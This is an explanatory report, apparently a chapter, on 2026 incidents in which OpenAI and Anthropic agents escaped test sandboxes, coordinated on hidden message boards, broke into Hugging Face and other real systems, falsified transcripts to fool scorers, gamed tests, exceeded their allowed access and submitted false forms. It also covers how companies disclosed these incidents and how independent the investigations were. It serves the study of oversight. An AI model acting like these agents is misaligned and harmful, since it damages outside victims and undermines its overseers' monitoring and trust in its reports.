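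## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI later let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, which is more than Cruise, Tesla or Waymo volunteered about their cars. The transcripts explain much of what the agents did, but OpenAI's security alerts and staff reports raise the question of why the company did not stop them sooner.

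### Warnings before the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have had no internet access and no contact with other agents. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to measure their full capabilities. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal store, and some found that they could use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

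This began in training runs two months earlier. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file asked any other agent that had it to upload a copy. OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date | What OpenAI had on record | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent's request for a missing file | No known response |
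| Late May | An internal team's sighting of an agent using the message board, and of forbidden internet access | No known escalation to security leaders |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders linked to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had administrator control of the store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
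| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests and investigated |

The response to the alert of 27 June is the hardest to defend. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the run continued. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it offline. Staff then closed the weaknesses they knew about. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the message board, but by 8 July agents had set up a new one and were on the internet again.

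OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Other employees had seen it in May and June, so the company had detected the problem without telling the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI released two accounts of this on the same day. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

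Each agent left a transcript of its reasoning, often in blunt terms. These transcripts were the most informative record, but no one was reading them. OpenAI already had automated monitors that could search such reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a little generous, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

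### Two companies investigate the same attack

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

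Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems, where agents were taking administrator control of a research cluster. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI computer during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

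That was quick, but it is weak evidence of candour. Cruise could leave the dragging out of its reports because few people outside the company had the video. In OpenAI's case, the victim had kept its own records, which already pointed to OpenAI, so silence would have been very risky.

### What the outside researchers could ask

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

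They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them in use or meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions, all of which concern the agents and the test. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had wanted a broader review, and in late July it called for independent inquiries into what drives such misbehaviour and how training produces it, The Decoder reported.

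No outsider therefore examined why staff let the run continue on 27 June, the decision that bears most directly on misconduct. Nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion. The on-call staff's advice was a mistake if they misread an unfamiliar alert, but closer to recklessness if they understood that agents were escaping their sandboxes and kept the run going to save time. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. The European Union has made its own inquiries.

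Within its limits, the investigation improved on OpenAI's account. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were looking for clues about how OpenAI would score them.

### Tracing 100 messages

A set of transcripts can be accurate and still omit the worst runs, so the researchers checked for missing transcripts using the message board, which a different system had recorded. They took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had not handed over an agent's transcript, the search would have found no author for that agent's messages.

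For the first attempt, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could match only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the set of transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

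OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It chose these by a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym run by the two models involved that had touched the message board during the week of the attack. The researchers drew a new sample of 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Traced to the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Traced to an agent, but not to the exact action | 6 |
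| No author found | 1 |

Agents in the set had written 99 of the 100 messages, and Wijk and colleagues infer that the set includes the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But some transcripts break off early or lack short passages, so the set captures only a little over 90 per cent of what those agents did there. Because the sample was only 100 messages, a standard calculation suggests that the share of messages someone could trace to an exact action might be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent.

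The check would also miss an agent that worked alone or communicated somewhere other than the board. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, whereas an auditor looking for hidden debts can start from a bank's records. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages earlier and fail, but they had no transcripts from the last few days. Hugging Face's server logs would have been a more independent starting point for checking the attack itself.

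The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, which an aircraft's data recorder would have kept. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

OpenAI did not hand over the fuller set at once. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader collection of data, but said they could go on without it if they were free to describe the gap. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would have taken much longer. On 7 August the researchers submitted a draft that described the transcripts as a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to see more. It may not have wanted them to publish that weakness, or it may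 by then have had time to gather the data.

### AI agents as investigators

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The three researchers could not read a thousand transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then read selected passages themselves.

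GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The researchers did not find it lying to them, but they could not be sure they would have noticed. They did catch other faults. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's disguised attempt to alter Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

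Such errors affect some findings more than others. An agent also traced the 100 messages, but a person can check a proposed match by comparing the message with the transcript. A missed match would make the set look less complete than it was. A claim that something never happened is much harder to check. The agents' first search for deception missed the falsified entries in the transcripts, and a later search specifically for those entries still missed some of them.

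A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack, but OpenAI might have refused to let a rival's model read its raw transcripts. The researchers would also still have had to trust the model's work, since they could have checked only some of it.

### Falsified entries in the transcripts

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. Many had concluded from a published paper about the test that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so they could have passed by submitting it.

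At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, and by a looser count, about half did. Ninety-six transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, contained entries that misstated the agent's actions or their results. The false entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had rewritten an earlier entry or used a falsified transcript to hide cheating. They add that skilful falsification would be hard to detect.

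OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so the two statements conflict unless the graders and monitors read a different record. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. The evidence against the agents came mostly from the rest of the transcript, including their reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. If developers penalised agents for what they wrote there, the reasoning might become less candid, just as pilots might report fewer mistakes without protection from penalties.

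### Whether a check can deter an agent

The agents changed their behaviour because they expected a check, and many held back an answer they already had. But they looked for ways to hide their cheating rather than give it up, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. KPMG's staff had reacted similarly when they improved the files that inspectors were going to read.

A likely reason is that most of these agents had nothing to lose. An agent with an impossible task scores zero whether it stops honestly or a scorer catches it cheating. The loss L in the deterrence formula is then zero, so even certain detection would not deter it. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

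Agents that still had something to lose were sometimes more careful. Some warned newcomers not to look at the leaked answers because they thought a transcript containing one would fail. Another had prepared to tamper with the scoring but dropped the plan minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit. If agents respond to such stakes, a check should work better when an honest admission of failure earns some credit. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

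The incident was not an experiment, and it offers little support for any general rule about AI systems. It had no comparison groups, such as agents that expected no check or agents that expected a person to read their transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and both investigations found little sign that they were trying to deceive OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent. Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part, which suggests that they held back without any threat.

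Deterring an agent would not deter its developer, because the prospect of a check on the model's behaviour does not change a manager's reasons for ignoring an alert.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI let the researchers describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. After feedback from OpenAI, they made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

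Critics argue that the investigators were not really independent. OpenAI chose them, set the dates, supplied the data and had final say over what they could reveal, and it could then tell the public that outsiders had looked into the incident. The NTSB, by contrast, did not need Boeing's permission to decide which questions to answer when it investigated the door plug. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that six days was a short time and that the researchers had relied on AI agents with poor judgement. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers had reported both limitations themselves.

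They had also conceded that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. In their defence, they say that they stand by their findings, that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and staff, and that METR's work depends on good relations with developers. The terms were also better than those of October 2025, when METR had to get OpenAI's approval for an entire post about the company's safety testing (METR, 2025).

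The defence is fairly convincing for the specific findings, because the researchers reported falsified transcripts and the gap in OpenAI's first set of data, both of which were unflattering to the company. Readers have less reason to trust the report's emphasis and tone, because they can't see the draft OpenAI commented on. Whatever its quality, an investigation that excluded the company's decisions could do little to deter bad decisions.

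### The autumn dispute over editorial control

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control by the developer. OpenAI agreed within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text.

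The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. This fear is reasonable, but keeping such information secret can also make a model's behaviour harder to explain. For instance, OpenAI removed details from the Hugging Face report about how it had trained and used the model that led the attack. Those details might have helped a rival, but they might also have helped others work out why the model behaved as it did. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings, and protection from retaliation.

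Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Newer evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

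OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model of that kind led the attack on Hugging Face.

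Thezvi considers the agreements worthwhile but well short of Altman's promise, and none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation objected more strongly, saying that the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, and thezvi does not judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even so, the dismissals may lead other employees to tell future evaluators less. That matters because Dyck and colleagues found that employees were among the people most likely to expose corporate fraud.

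### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones by 20 July. It then withdrew the main model from use, but did not find and shut down the last running version from the same family until 29 July. It isolated research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Staff are expected to pause a run if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. New rules on what the company would disclose followed in September.

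OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings on the intrusion.

The intrusion was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold, as Fortune (2026) reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first attributed the pause to Astra's abilities. It later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them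 more urgent. So a test result and an earlier promise may have done as much as the intrusion to stop the training. If so, OpenAI acted on a record before Astra had harmed anyone, but the two causes can't be separated because the pause came only weeks after the intrusion had publicly embarrassed the company.

The damage to another company and that company's public disclosure are the most likely reasons that OpenAI made the other changes when it did. OpenAI had records of the message board from May, a specific alert in June and, on 5 July, proof that agents had gained administrator control of the store. It resumed testing two days after finding that proof, and made far-reaching changes only after the damage and disclosure. The comparison is imperfect, since by 19 July the agents had also penetrated much further into OpenAI's own systems, and staff might have reacted strongly to that alone.

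The records then determined many of the repairs. Staff reread old transcripts and found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious during training, so they directed new training at both. The 30-minute rule likewise addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff saw the alert, understood roughly what it meant and let the run continue.

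## What AI companies disclosed in 2026 and what prompted them

More cases became known in the months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Outside researchers exposed one, and companies found others by searching old transcripts that nobody had read closely. The dates show how long the companies took to notice what their systems had done, and then to tell anyone.

### Messages on a German wiki

DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts to it, using it as a message board much as other agents had used OpenAI's internal package store.

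An old wiki probably suited agents that could fetch web pages but had no permission to edit them. Browsers use GET requests to load pages and normally use a different kind of request to change something. Some early wikis also accept edits through GET requests, so a tool meant only for reading can leave messages. The software developer Simon Willison writes on his blog that when someone asked an AI model for sites with this feature, it listed the wiki program UseModWiki second.

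Some of the agents' pages had disappeared from the site before outsiders took an interest, but the wiki's software had kept a history of edits. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, in a project led by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, rebuilt the deleted pages from that history and published their report on 4 September. OpenAI did not run the wiki, so it could not choose which edits the researchers saw, remove passages from their report or ask for changes of tone. It had been able to do all three with the Hugging Face transcripts.

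OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged not disclosing it. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Techzine reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had handled Hugging Face as a security incident, with an established procedure for telling people, but had regarded the wiki as a research finding.

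Whether the silence was misconduct depends on whether OpenAI owed anyone a report. The company said neither it nor the AI field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's developers intended. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. However, thousands of posts on a dormant wiki may not count as a serious incident, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to hide the episode permanently.

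The edit history was a good record of what the agents wrote, but it gave little evidence of who ran them, and outsiders had trouble attributing the conduct without OpenAI's confirmation. Volunteers looking for similar activity had traced likely agents to at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a high school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consisted of only a few posts, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites to any company. Fortune (2026) described agents on newly discovered sites as "seemingly built by OpenAI", but at that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

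### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised framework for disclosing such cases, which has three tracks and sets deadlines of six and twelve business days. Alongside it, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, as quoted in Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*. That month OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

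OpenAI announced the framework twelve days after the Nightingale report, while admitting that it had kept the wiki to itself. So the exposure almost certainly caused the new rules, or at least their timing. The rules are a repair made after the fact, but they could still make later deterrence easier. In August, an employee who wanted to keep a case quiet could argue that no rule required OpenAI to publish it, but now OpenAI has made a public promise that people can accuse it of breaking.

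A disclosure deadline is hard to enforce if outsiders don't know when the company discovered the incident. If staff notice an incident on 1 October, spend a month discussing it and then record 1 November as the date of discovery, the company could publish a few days later and appear to have met the deadline. Outsiders would need its internal messages to see that it was late.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

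Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It wanted to know whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest cases dated from April.

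The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware, and Claude used the credentials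 it obtained there to get further into the company's systems.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and had identified the three incidents by the second day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, because Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they had missed. Anthropic would still have taken some risk by staying silent, since Irregular and its own employees knew about the cases and journalists were looking for more. But it could probably have waited much longer than three days.

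Of these cases, it also comes closest to an example of one company's exposure changing another's conduct. Nobody outside Anthropic had asked to see its logs when it halted its tests. The company may have feared being the next one in the news. Its engineers had also learned from OpenAI's announcement about a danger they had not checked for, which may have been reason enough to stop. The dates are consistent with either motive.

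The transcripts had prevented nothing before July. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Although the connection was open by accident, running models geared toward attack without close monitoring was a deliberate decision about precautions.

### The incident that the first search missed

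The July count was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic staff noticed a set of tests with internet access that the first search had missed. The tests included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

The company had used an AI agent to decide which transcripts to search, because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. After the omission, it searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases shows the method can work, but four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents it misses.

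Preparing the material for an outside reader therefore exposed a gap before METR had read any of it. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks, could be extended, and let employees share confidential information.

Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it blamed them mainly on faulty test setups, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. By September it thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that would have required them to stop, and had pursued their task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

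The evidence for this came largely from rerunning the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at a chosen point, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, although it then admitted more readily that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Similar tests suggested that the research model had behaved well by chance, since it usually carried on attacking when rerun.

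The July account of the Opus 4.7 case mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September account added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account came out quickly, but the September one would have given the affected company's customers a better idea of the damage.

These findings make transcripts harder to use as evidence. A transcript can preserve every word of a model's reasoning and still mislead its reader about why the model acted. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other cases but missed the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated misled them. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic published the Mythos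 5 transcript so that other researchers could check its interpretation.

Anthropic made several changes before that report. It paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes practices that outside evaluators must follow when they use its models with reduced safeguards. These requirements addressed a known problem, since all four break-ins had involved tests from one evaluator.

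### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious behaviour, including in tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case, in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted real forms, got round restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool.

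In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency that received it. Separately, PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that, according to a US State Department official, an Anthropic model filed 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications.

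*AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, an article in HuffPost's Greek edition, dates the 19 applications to August 2026, which conflicts with the official's date. The delay would be about two months if the article is right and about fourteen if the official is. The official's date is probably the better one, because the official's department received the forms.

In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information,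 but not submitting forms.

A spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found a copy in their own records, where it had been for 81 days. Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, and an officer could not have known from the form that a machine had written it. Anthropic's transcript showed that Claude was the author. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

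Anthropic's responses over these months look more like a series of repairs than a general change of conduct. In July it stopped its cybersecurity tests, which had produced the break-ins. The automated process that sent the murder tip continued until Anthropic discovered the tip in late September. By then the company had cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests, and in October it did so for all internal evaluations. A cautious company might have done this in July, but it would have lost tests that need real websites to be realistic.

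A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". PJ Media points out that the task force's statement specified no penalty for failing to report. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed the cases to the task force on the day it published them.

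### Who wanted the names kept secret

Anthropic left most of the organisations in its October report unnamed, saying that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Axios identified one on 25 October, reporting that Claude had used an access token to get vote totals from the state of Georgia without paying the usual fee. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude had not changed any voting records or entered the voter registration system.

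The case became public nine days before the midterm elections. Anthropic had told Georgia and the White House weeks earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Reportedly Accessed Paywalled Georgia Election Data Ahead of Midterms*, and federal officials had reportedly urged the state to disclose it sooner. A victim can have its own reasons for silence, such as embarrassment about a weak website, so the developer is not always responsible for a late public announcement. The date the developer tells the victim is a fairer measure of the developer's candour.

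### Australia's Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into the site while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

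Nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages, tabled in parliament in November after a senator asked for them, show what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
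| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old runs, which it had begun doing after the Hugging Face incident. That helps to explain the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff already knew which government's website the agent had entered. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A limit of twelve business days from 12 August, the longer deadline in OpenAI's later framework, would have expired on 28 August.

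OpenAI then sent its notice to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours, and it took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. The government was responsible for some of that delay, but a company with OpenAI's resources could have telephoned. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the timing and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

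The email went out five or six days after the Nightingale report on the wiki, when OpenAI was already facing questions about what else it had not disclosed. The publicity may have caused the email to be sent sooner, or the technical checks may have just finished. Australia responded by setting up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. It also planned to move the statistics to a better-protected website, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

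In a comparable case at Google, the company's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a Ukrainian news report on the Medicare breach. The case was public by late September, less than five months later, but that interval alone does not show how long Google took to notice the break-ins or warn the companies. The same article describes the Gemini case as the first known escape of its kind from a controlled test. Anthropic's models had broken into real companies earlier, in January and April, when nobody yet knew to look for such break-ins.

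### Were later incidents disclosed faster?

The next table lists the cases in the order they happened. The last column gives the time from the event to the day the company first told the victim or the public.

| Case | Event | Company noticed | First notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 19 visa forms | August 2025 (disputed) | Probably late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | About 14 months |
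| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 7–8 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three break-ins | April | 24 July | 27 July | 3–4 months |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May–July | Weeks before 4 September | 5 September, after outsiders published | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July | 21 July, after the victim published | 11 days |
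| Anthropic, false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

The delays in this list appear to shrink over the year, as they would even if companies had not become any faster at disclosing incidents. An October list can include a July incident only if the company disclosed it within a few months.

Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and companies always disclose one of each month's incidents after one month, another after two months, and so on up to ten. At the end of October, nine of January's incidents are public, with an average delay of five months. Only three of July's are public, with an average delay of two months, because companies have not yet disclosed the other seven. A reader comparing the two months would conclude that disclosure had become faster and incidents rarer, although neither had changed.

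Measuring the time between noticing an incident and reporting it avoids much of this problem, and that time did not clearly get shorter. Anthropic took three days to notify the victims it could reach in July, and nine days to notify the Philadelphia police in the autumn. OpenAI took two days to announce its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and at least 29 days to notify Australia. The later cases were less severe, which may be why the companies took longer. The cases are too few, and the kinds of harm too different, to show a trend in either direction.

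The companies did change how far back they looked. Before 21 July, neither had reported finding these old incidents. By September, Anthropic had searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts as in its first review.

### Why more reports need not mean more misconduct

Reports became more frequent in the autumn partly because companies were searching harder for incidents and counting more minor ones. Anthropic's October report includes cases that it would have left out of its July report, such as a model shortening a web address to get round a length limit. The rise in incidents from one report to the next therefore doesn't show that Claude misbehaved more over time, and some of the visa forms may have been filed before any of the break-ins.

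Most of the incidents were also not misconduct by the developer. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests were connected to the internet. A developer that says nothing about a confirmed breach for a month, without explaining why, could be behaving worse than one that promptly reports ten minor breaches.

Ranking companies by how few incidents they report would favour those that look for them least, as with crash counts. If a company never reads its transcripts, it has nothing to disclose, and a reporting deadline that runs from when it learns of an incident never starts. An AI expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had further incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed.

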